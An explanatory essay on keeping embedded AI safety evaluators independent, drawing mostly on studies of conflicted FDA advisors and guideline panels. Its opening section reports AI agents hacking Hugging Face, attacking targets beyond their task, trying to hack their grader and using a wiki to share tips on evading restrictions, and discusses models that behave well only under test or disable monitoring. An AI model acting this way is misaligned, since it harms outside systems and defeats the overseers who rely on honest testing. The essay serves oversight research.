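# Keeping Embedded AI Safety Advisors Independent: Evidence from Conflicted Medical Experts

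## What embedded safety advisors do and how a conflict of interest can bias them

A safety advisor is an outside expert who gives an AI company judgments on safety but doesn't make its decisions. One kind is the embedded evaluator, a person or team from an outside organization who assesses the company's risks from inside it, with access close to an employee's. The practice began in the fall of 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, are among the few frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Both promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and by late November both had agreements with outside organizations.

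Such advice is useful only if the advisor would report bad news. An evaluator who spends months in a company's offices needs the company's permission to stay, makes friends there and may later want a job there. Embedding evaluators in AI companies is too new for anyone to have measured how those ties affect their findings. Medicine has had the same problem for much longer. Many doctors who advise drug regulators or write treatment guidelines also take money from drug companies, and researchers have spent decades comparing their advice with that of colleagues who take none.

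### What an evaluator can learn from inside

An outside tester usually gets a finished or nearly finished model, sends it prompts and studies the answers. This black-box testing can establish that a model is able to carry out a dangerous task. Testers have anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days before release. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has had early access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, described the limits of black-box testing in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, he said, a tester may also need the instructions around the model, its tools and permissions, the safety controls and the logs of what it tried to do. Even then, he said, a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that no tester happened to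 set up.

Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, points out that a model with this "evaluation awareness" could behave well during a test and differently after release. More tests of the same kind do little to solve this problem, and Apollo argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a wider role for embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Evaluators who can read the records of a training run can see which behavior the company rewarded and when a problem first appeared, while testers with only the finished model have to guess.

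Companies guard those records because competitors could copy their contents. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer look at the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than an outsider realistically can. The outsider's advantage is expertise in scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), since one organization can apply the same research at several developers. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal practice among developers.

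A company may also keep incidents to itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had hacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that researchers later found an earlier episode OpenAI had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might have caught this at the time, but a tester of the next model had no way to learn of it. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei acknowledged in an essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

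### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, the same week that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that both Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He proposed to "pace" development by continuing to train models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Embedded evaluators are the first step because they would let outsiders verify that a company keeps such promises.

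Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as an example of a suitable organization. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, responded favorably too, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), though his own suggestion that week was that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Within days, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had backed a letter setting conditions for embedding, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full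 access* (The News International, 2026).

On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
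- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

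Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord "advocated similar steps" to embedding. That reading is generous, because an auditor who visits occasionally would satisfy the third layer as Mascellino describes it, without a desk inside the company or an employee's access. The difference between the accord and embedding mattered by November, when OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, and judged that the program fell short of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed that it fell short.

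The companies had their own reasons to make these offers. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that the plan came from the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Other critics suspected both companies of promoting regulation that would shield them from competition and liability. However, in his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, so that companies, including Anthropic, could not opt out.

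### Evaluators, advisors, trustees and staff

Other people also oversee safety at an AI company, and their positions differ in ways that affect their independence. An individual advisor, such as a professor paid to review a draft risk report, sees only what the company sends. A trustee has formal power. Anthropic, for example, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company would elect some of its directors. An embedded evaluator sees far more than the professor but has none of the trustee's power. Ziegler said of outside evaluators in general, "We really have no veto": they can document a risk and force the company to make an informed decision, but the company makes the final decision.

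A company's in-house safety staff know the most about its systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed in 2023, says internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, while outside assessors bring independent methods and a fresh perspective. But the company pays its in-house staff and can overrule or fire them. Basu recounts that on the day of the accord, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took OpenAI's firings that fall as further evidence of the danger.

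An embedded evaluator differs from in-house staff mainly in having a different employer, and that difference can become small. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, said in the same CNBC story that if AI companies pick the evaluators, control what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department.

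### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defines it as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, whether or not any influence occurs.

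Under either definition, a conflict of interest is a situation, so a doctor who takes a drug company's money has one even if every judgment the doctor makes is sound. The secondary interest can be an ordinary one, such as wanting to earn a living. Thompson argues for acting on the situation because outsiders can rarely see motives, so removing the temptation is safer than waiting for proof that somebody gave in to it. A conflict is more serious when the secondary interest is more likely to sway the judgment and when more harm would follow. The likelihood grows with the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. Embedded evaluators have a long, close relationship with the company. They also have wide discretion, because their primary interest is an accurate account of the company's risks, and much of that account rests on judgment.

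Some conflicts of interest come from financial ties, meaning any payment, grant, shareholding, job or prospect of a job that links an advisor to a company with a stake in the advice. A displeased company can stop fees and grants, bad news can lower the value of shares, and the hope of a job can influence someone the company has never paid. Other conflicts come from ties that don't involve money from the company. Every embedded evaluator has access dependence, which is the need for the company's continued permission to do its work. Friendship and marriage also count, as do shared funders, such as a donor who pays for the evaluator's work and owns part of the company.

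In AI these personal ties are easy to find. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Critics also point to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Companies and safety officials defended the ties to Curi, saying that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. That may well be true, and it explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless.

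### Three routes from a tie to a favorable judgment

*Deliberate favor* is the simplest form of bias. An evaluator knows that a finding deserves harsher wording but softens it, hoping the company will renew the contract or consider them for future work.

*Self-serving reasoning* can bias even an honest evaluator. Suppose a log shows that a model switched off a monitoring tool, which could be a bug or evasion. An evaluator who wants to avoid a fight with the host company may scrutinize the evidence for evasion more closely than the evidence for a bug, and stop looking once a bug seems plausible. Each step feels like ordinary care, and the evaluator sincerely believes the conclusion, so a penalty for lying would not prevent the bias.

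*Selection* happens before any work begins. The company picks experts who already think well of it or its methods, so the bias doesn't depend on changing anyone's opinion. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. Anthropic's (2026) policy framework, published in June, would require developers to engage external evaluators, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that at least one of them would need to have no financial ties to the developer. To stop "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient auditor, Anthropic proposed a system that rates evaluators and assigns them. The developer would still hire the evaluator, so "no financial ties" presumably means no ties other than the fee.

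### What a correlation can and cannot establish

Most of the medical evidence consists of comparisons between experts with ties and experts without. Suppose that 200 experts vote on whether a product is safe enough to sell. Of the 100 with a tie to the company, 80 vote yes; of the 100 without one, 60 do. The *risk ratio* is one probability divided by the other:

0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33

Experts with a tie were a third more likely to vote yes. The *odds ratio* uses odds in place of probabilities, that is, the number of yes votes for each no vote. The odds are 80/20 = 4 in the group with ties and 60/40 = 1.5 in the other:

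4 / 1.5 = 2.67

Both ratios equal 1 when the groups do not differ. They are nearly equal when the outcome is rare and further apart when it is common. For example, if 2 in 100 members of one group vote yes and 1 in 100 of the other do, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. Yes votes on expert panels are common, so an odds ratio of 2.67 does not mean that conflicted experts were 2.67 times as likely to vote yes. Researchers report odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for other factors, produces them. They usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 1, the data do not rule out that the groups are alike.

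Neither ratio explains why ties and yes votes go together. The ties may have changed 20 votes from no to yes, whether or not the voters were aware of it. Or the company may have given money to people who already liked the product, in which case the ties changed no votes. This would be a selection effect, a difference between the groups that existed before the ties. It can arise even if the company doesn't intend it, because a leading specialist in a treatment is likely both to believe in it and to attract consulting work from its maker. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by comparing the same expert's votes on companies with and without a tie, or before and after a payment. Assigning ties at random would be the best method, but it is seldom possible.

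A panel that leans toward the company is a problem for anyone relying on its advice, whether fees swayed the experts or the company picked experts who already agreed with it. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Removing the fee won't change the opinion of an expert who agreed with the company all along, so in that case the remedy is to change who chooses the experts.

### Four safeguards

Disclosure means telling those who use the advice about a tie, without removing the tie. Recusal keeps a person with such a tie out of a particular discussion, assessment or vote. Nominal pay is a fee so low that the advisor does not depend on it. External funding is money for the assessment that the assessed company neither provides nor controls.

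Some of these safeguards suit embedded advisors better than others. Disclosure leaves any bias in the advice and relies on the reader to correct for it. Recusal suits a committee that judges a different company's product at each meeting, since a member can sit out one vote and return for the next. But an embedded team with a tie to its host has the same conflict on every question. Nominal pay and external funding address financial conflicts, but not those that come from friendship or from depending on the company for access. They also do not address bias in selection as long as the company decides which evaluators to admit.

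## Financial ties and votes on FDA drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it asks committees of outside experts for advice on many of the harder decisions. The experts hear the evidence in public, discuss it and vote. An official reads out members' financial ties at the start of the meeting, and the transcript records how each member voted, so researchers have been able to match ties to votes over many years. The FDA chooses the members, so these studies cover experts already screened by someone other than the drug company, whereas AI companies pick their own evaluators.

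### Who votes and which ties they report

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) counts about 30 of these committees. Most members serve terms of up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs a particular specialty. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 core voting members, including a consumer representative. A committee may also have a nonvoting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules.

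Committee votes are only advice, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the FDA followed them in a majority of cases from 2010 to 2021. When the FDA and its advisors disagreed, the FDA was more likely to be the one favoring approval.

Before each meeting, members use a confidential form to report current investments, jobs, patents, contracts and grants, and any consulting or speaking work in the past 12 months. The form covers ties to the sponsor and to any competitor that the decision could affect, and the holdings of a spouse or dependent child count as the member's own. It can't include a payment that a company first offers after the vote.

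Federal law bars members from meetings that could affect their own finances. If FDA staff find such a conflict, they either recuse the member or grant a waiver that lets the member take part. The FDA can grant a waiver if the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. Some waivers allow a member to join the discussion but not vote. In January 2025 the FDA let a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms take part in a meeting on an injection for leg pain. It reasoned that the committee needed the member's expertise and that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The agency must publish a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

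Other ties, called "appearance issues", fall outside the financial statute but could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality, such as a close relationship with someone who has money at stake. The FDA can authorize these members to take part too, but federal ethics rules generally prevent it from publishing the authorization. One study that GAO reviewed counted 201 of these authorizations across 385 meetings from 2008 to 2014, or about one for every two meetings. Most voting studies rely on the ties that officials read out, so they would normally count these members as having no tie. If appearance issues also sway votes, the comparison group contains some of the bias, and the measured difference between the groups is too small.

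### The first vote counts

In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without such ties. If the members with ties had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting became well known because the split was so wide, so it is a poor guide to how committees typically vote.

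*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 through 2004. Peter Lurie, the lead author, worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure practices. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Members were recused in only 1% of their appearances. The analysis of voting was limited to 76 meetings, because half of the 221 dealt with general questions rather than a particular product, and others had no usable yes-or-no vote.

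The researchers calculated a risk ratio for each meeting, comparing members with and without ties, and took a weighted average of the ratios. Each ratio compares members who judged the same drug on the same evidence, so broad support for a drug doesn't show up as bias. But the method can use only meetings where members disagreed and at least one had a tie, and 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous. That left 11 meetings for ties to the sponsor, 18 for ties to a competitor and 23 for ties to either.

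Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than members without ties to vote for the sponsor's drug. Members with ties to the sponsor seemed less likely to vote for it, although with 11 meetings the estimate was very uncertain. The researchers checked these results with a simulation. It assigned each member with a tie a random vote, with the probability of a yes equal to the proportion of yes votes among members without ties at the same meeting. After 100,000 rounds, the simulation predicted 29.5 yes votes from members with competitor ties. They had actually cast 36, which was more than chance would easily explain.

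The FDA accepted the calculations but objected to the interpretation. A vote for a new drug usually hurts the maker of a rival drug, so a member with a tie to that maker who votes yes is voting against that financial interest. The agency concluded that the study was evidence against the claim that financial ties biased the votes. It then commissioned a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to extend the analysis. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, obtained Lurie's data, added committees on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, and extended the period to March 2008, which gave them 172 meetings with usable votes.

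| Tie | Risk ratio for a yes vote, Lurie and colleagues (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio for a yes vote, Ackerley and colleagues (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

The estimates are in the same direction in both studies, but in the larger one all three intervals include 1. The interval for competitor ties is also wider in the larger study, even though that study covered roughly three times as many meetings. More data normally narrows an interval, so the original result was probably less precise than it looked. The simulation still showed more yes votes than expected from members with competitor ties, 95 against 82.5.

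Lurie and colleagues offered three explanations for the odd pattern. They had too few meetings to measure the effect of sponsor ties. The FDA may have screened out people with serious ties to the sponsor more strictly than those with ties to competitors. Or a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favorable attitude to industry, which would be a selection effect. If so, which company it was wouldn't matter much, and the FDA's point about rivals wouldn't address the problem. In testimony nearly two decades later for CSPI (2024), another consumer group, Lurie still described the relationship as "small".

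### Would the committees have decided differently?

Both teams also recounted each vote without the members who had ties. Lurie and colleagues found that this would have made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8. Much of that imbalance is arithmetic rather than evidence of bias. If a panel votes 12–0 for a drug and two members have ties, removing them leaves 10–0, so the margin shrinks by two even though everyone agreed. When Ackerley and colleagues set aside the unanimous votes, the count for sponsor ties went from 49 less favorable and 19 more favorable to a nearly even 19 and 18. For competitor ties, some imbalance remained, at 35 to 19.

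Removing members with financial ties didn't reverse any recommendation in Lurie's data. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that this held for all 221 meetings, but it can only apply to the 76 with votes that the researchers analyzed. In the larger sample, removing these members would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes. Six of those changes would have broken or created a tie vote, with three helping the product and three hurting it. The seventh would have reversed a 9–6 vote in May 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, outweighed its risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing.

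John Calfee, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute who sometimes consulted for industry, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the conflicts were "apparently not very important". Lurie answered that nobody would accept such a standard for a jury. Lurie has a point, because a bias that rarely changes the result can still change it when the vote is close, which is when the FDA most needs good advice. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a later example in which the FDA's cancer committee considered whether three immunotherapies should keep approvals granted on early evidence. Members with waivers voted to keep them more than three-quarters of the time, and the other experts did so two-thirds of the time. One of the six outcomes would have been different without the members who had waivers.

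### Ties to one company and ties to several

Neither of these studies separated members who worked only for the sponsor from members who worked for the sponsor and its rivals. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, did so with a much larger set of votes. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. A logistic regression compared each group with members who had no ties:

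- Members with ties to the sponsor alone had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor (p = 0.03).
- Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16 (p = 0.48), which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.
- Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97 (p = 0.005).

The Milbank Quarterly's summary of the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, also reports results for other ties. Members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, also tended to vote more favorably. Members with ties only to competitors showed no detectable bias. Those who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favor the sponsor than members with no ties at all.

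One possible explanation for this difference is that someone with a single client has more to lose from offending it than someone with five. Opposing interests may also partly cancel out, since a yes vote that pleases one client may hurt another. Or the difference may be a selection effect, since several companies will seek out a leading specialist for their expertise, while a member who works for only one may have joined because they believed in its drug. An advisory board seat fits all of these explanations, because it brings a fee and regular contact with the company's staff, and the company chooses who gets it.

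Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a medical publisher, that "not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would "lose some good along with the bad". That is reasonable, but the evidence for a difference between sponsor-only and shared ties is weaker than it looks. Only the result for sponsor-only ties is statistically significant, which doesn't establish that the two differ from each other. Working back from the p-values gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.04 to 2.14 for sponsor-only ties and 0.77 to 1.75 for shared ties. The intervals overlap for most of their length, and the difference between the estimates is only about as large as its standard error. The same calculation gives about 1.6 to 15 for sponsor-only advisory boards, so that effect is probably real but could be modest or very large. The study also examined many kinds of tie, and the most extreme of many results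 tends to overstate the true effect.

An organization that evaluates several rival AI companies is somewhat like a committee member with ties to both a drug's sponsor and its competitors. One that depends on a single company is more like a member who serves only on the sponsor's advisory board. Pham-Kanter's results give only a weak reason to prefer the first arrangement, because rival drug makers usually want opposite votes on a drug, whereas AI companies might all prefer a lenient evaluator.

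### What an odds ratio of 1.49 does to a panel

Suppose that a member without ties votes yes 60% of the time. The odds of a yes vote are then:

0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

A member with ties to the sponsor alone has odds 1.49 times as high:

1.5 × 1.49 = 2.235

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one:

2.235 / 3.235 = 0.69

The tie goes with an increase from 60% to about 69%. If a panel of twelve has two such members, the expected number of extra yes votes is:

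2 × (0.69 − 0.60) = 0.18

Raising two members' chance of voting yes from 60% to 69% adds about 0.2 yes votes per meeting. A panel of twelve needs seven votes for a majority. If all twelve vote independently with a 60% chance of yes, they reach a majority 66.5% of the time. With two members at 69%, the chance of a majority rises to 70.5%. For members who serve on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds ratio of 4.97 would raise the chance of a yes vote from 60% to 88%. Two such members would add almost 0.6 yes votes per meeting and raise the chance of a majority to about 79%.

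The independence assumption is unrealistic. Twelve independent voters, each with a 60% chance of voting yes, would all vote yes only about twice in a thousand meetings, whereas nearly half the votes in Lurie's sample were unanimous. Some drugs are plainly good or plainly bad, so members agree and a couple of biased votes make no difference. When the case is closely balanced, those votes can matter much more than the average suggests.

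The calculation also counts only the members' own votes. A respected specialist may persuade others during the discussion, and as Lurie told the *Los Angeles Times*, the person in the next seat may influence a member without a conflict. If the two members with ties made each of the other ten only 2 percentage points more likely to vote yes, that would add another 0.2 yes votes, the same amount as their own bias. Removing their votes afterwards would leave this influence in the result.

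Lurie and colleagues tested for such an influence by checking whether panels with a higher share of conflicted members voted yes more often, and found no relationship. In the larger sample, Ackerley and colleagues found a weak relationship for sponsor ties, which disappeared when they excluded unanimous votes. These tests could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points, since panels differ in many other ways, especially in the drugs they judge. The FDA was concerned enough about the possibility to replace voting aloud with a simultaneous vote in 2007, a reform that Urfalino and Costa (2010) describe in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*. Members still hear their colleagues argue, but no longer hear their votes before casting their own.

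### Why later studies disagree

*FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), a study by the Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University's law school, found almost no difference in voting between members with and without financial ties. It covers 5,719 votes at 316 meetings between 1997 and 2012. Experts with ties voted for approval 64.2% of the time and experts without ties 62.6%, an odds ratio of about 1.07. The gap was much wider among consumer representatives (69.0% against 55.9%) and patient representatives (85.7% against 68.2%), but these groups were small and neither gap reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The institute had a potential conflict of interest because its board of overseers included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, although its results for experts are close to those of the FDA's own contractor.

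Two of the researchers, the lawyer and economist James Cooper and the economist Joseph Golec, later published a revised analysis, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019). It found a consistent but weak positive relationship between financial ties and yes votes when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader measure, the relationship was significantly negative, meaning that members with ties were less likely to vote for approval.

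Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a tie. Ackerley and colleagues recorded 695 ties to competitors and 212 to sponsors, so a measure that combines the two mostly describes members with ties to competitors and could hide bias among the few whose only ties are to the sponsor. This doesn't fully explain the difference from Pham-Kanter's results, though. Her estimates for sponsor-only ties and for shared ties are both above 1, so no mixture of them would produce the 0.85 that Ackerley and colleagues found for sponsor ties. The remaining gap may come from the different years and committees, the comparison within meetings, or chance.

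These counts all leave out some indirect ties, such as when a patient representative takes no money from a drug company but helps run a charity that does. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined this indirect funding in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* and pointed out that the FDA has paid less attention to it than to its scientific members' ties.

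The FDA also screens out the most serious conflicts before anyone votes, by reviewing candidates' finances before appointing them and again before each meeting. During Lurie's study period, it automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. The remaining ties are mostly small. Ackerley and colleagues found that 83% of the consulting arrangements were worth $10,000 or less. A weak relationship between ties and votes among the remaining members could mean that money has little influence on experts, or that the FDA successfully keeps out the people it would influence. Voting records can't show which explanation is right, because the excluded people never voted.

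The FDA has much less control over who speaks during a meeting's public session than over who votes. Anyone may address the committee, and sponsors sometimes pay the travel costs of patients who favor their drug. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of this. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether financial ties were associated with members' votes. They found consistent evidence that public speakers with financial ties were more likely to speak in favor of the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Much of that difference is probably due to selection, because companies have little reason to pay for critics to attend.

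### Expertise that comes with ties

Drug companies and the FDA both want advice from the best specialists, so they often approach the same people. Comparing committee members who have financial ties with those who don't is therefore partly a comparison of more and less expert members. If greater expertise changes how members vote, researchers may mistake its effect for an effect of money, or one effect may hide the other.

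In *Experts and Financial Ties*, the economists Fanny Camara and Margaret Kyle tried to separate committee members' skill from their bias. They collected members' degrees, ages, fields and publications, and measured their industry ties from disclosures in scientific papers and reports to the government. Members with ties published more and received more grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. Camara and Kyle then built a statistical model of voting in which each member has a level of *skill*, the ability to judge a drug correctly, and a *bias*, the tendency to vote a particular way whatever the evidence. Members with ties had higher skill and were more likely to vote yes. However, removing the ties would have only slightly changed the probability that a member voted for a drug.

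Cooper and Golec likewise found that characteristics such as expertise explained votes better than money did. This could explain the negative result with their broader measure. If that measure picks out the most experienced researchers, and experience makes people harder to impress, members with many industry connections would vote "no" more often despite any bias. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit easily with Camara and Kyle, who also measured ties broadly and found more "yes" votes.

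Members who often vote for approval aren't necessarily wrong, so it would help to know which members were right. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) compared votes with the FDA's final decision and the reaction of the sponsor's share price. When the FDA approved a drug, members with ties were about 40% less likely than others to have disagreed. Committees that included members with ties also surprised investors less often. Golec and Cooper took these results as a sign that excluding such members could lower the quality of the advice.

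Neither benchmark is enough to support that conclusion. The FDA hears the committee's vote before it decides, so the vote itself partly causes their agreement. The agency also approved 73.2% of the drugs in the sample, and a member who favored every drug would agree with every approval. The share price reflects investors' attempts to predict what the committee will recommend, and they can predict a biased committee as easily as a fair one. A better test would check which drugs later turned out to be unsafe or ineffective.

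### The limits on waivers and what they changed

Congress tightened the rules in 2007, after the COX-2 vote and other disputed meetings. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act let the FDA waive a financial conflict only when the member's expertise was essential to the committee, and it limited the number of waivers per year. In August 2008, the FDA issued guidance saying it would no longer consider a waiver for anyone whose disqualifying interests, together with those of a spouse and minor children, exceeded $50,000. Together, the law and the guidance meant that the FDA normally excluded experts with significant financial ties.

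GAO cites two studies that found the number of waivers fell between 1997 and the early 2010s and linked the drop since late 2008 to the new law. The FDA also had trouble filling seats. According to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*, the agency had reduced the number of vacancies five years after the law but still missed its targets, especially on the drug committees. The head of the FDA's drug center said the near-prohibition made it hard to find people with experience in highly technical fields, and a coalition of 80 patient groups asked Congress to relax it.

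Lurie and colleagues had been less worried about a shortage. On 7 of the 16 committees in their data, members and consultants with ties accounted for 20% or fewer of appearances, which they took as evidence that the FDA could find enough experts without ties if it tried hard. But some specialties are harder to replace. They also mention a meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar, which no cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. Recusal removed a possible bias but also left the meeting without the expertise it most needed.

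In 2012 Congress removed the cap on waivers through the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. Waivers were still rare afterward, going to between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants each year from fiscal year 2015 through 2024. The two opioid committees issued 496 invitations between June 2018 and May 2025, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The committee on cancer drugs received 24 waivers from June 2018 through fiscal year 2024. Pham-Kanter's data end in 2011, so her results describe panels from before Congress removed the cap.

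The evidence is less clear on whether the stricter rules improved the advice. Cooper and Golec found that the 2007 law caused a sharp drop in members' average expertise, followed by an increase in votes for approval, the opposite of what its supporters expected. Less expert members may find a sponsor's presentation more convincing, which would explain the result. But the study compared votes before and after the law, and other changes around that time could also have affected them. The FDA introduced simultaneous voting in 2007, and companies may have brought stronger or weaker drugs to the committees in later years. The drop in expertise is easier to attribute to the law than the rise in approval votes, because excluding people with industry ties would directly remove many of the most published researchers.

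Outsiders now have less information about how the FDA makes these choices. The agency withdrew the 2008 guidance in 2019, intending to update it, but had not published a replacement by March 2026. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and, in the meantime, explain how it decides who has a conflict and who may take part. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed.

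## Treatment guidelines and vaccine panels: what recusal and exclusion achieve

Treatment guidelines affect patients more directly than the advice of FDA committees, because doctors use guidelines to choose treatments, while the FDA makes its own decision after hearing its committees. To produce a guideline, a medical society or public body convenes a panel of specialists, who review the research on a condition and write recommendations. Many of these specialists take money from companies whose products they assess. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found conflicts for 135 of the 254 people (53%) who wrote 45 Danish guidelines, but only one guideline included a statement disclosing any. Some organizations now go beyond disclosure and bar conflicted experts from voting or from joining the panel.

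### Favorable recommendations across 21 studies

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on whether authors with conflicts of interest recommend drugs and devices more often than authors without them. They found 21 studies, which covered clinical guidelines, reports of advisory committees like the FDA's, opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, which summarize research without a systematic search. For each type of document, they could pool four studies of financial conflicts.

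| Type of document | Documents pooled | Risk ratio for a favorable recommendation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93–1.69) |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 (0.99–1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91–7.55) |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97–1.49) |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09–1.44) |

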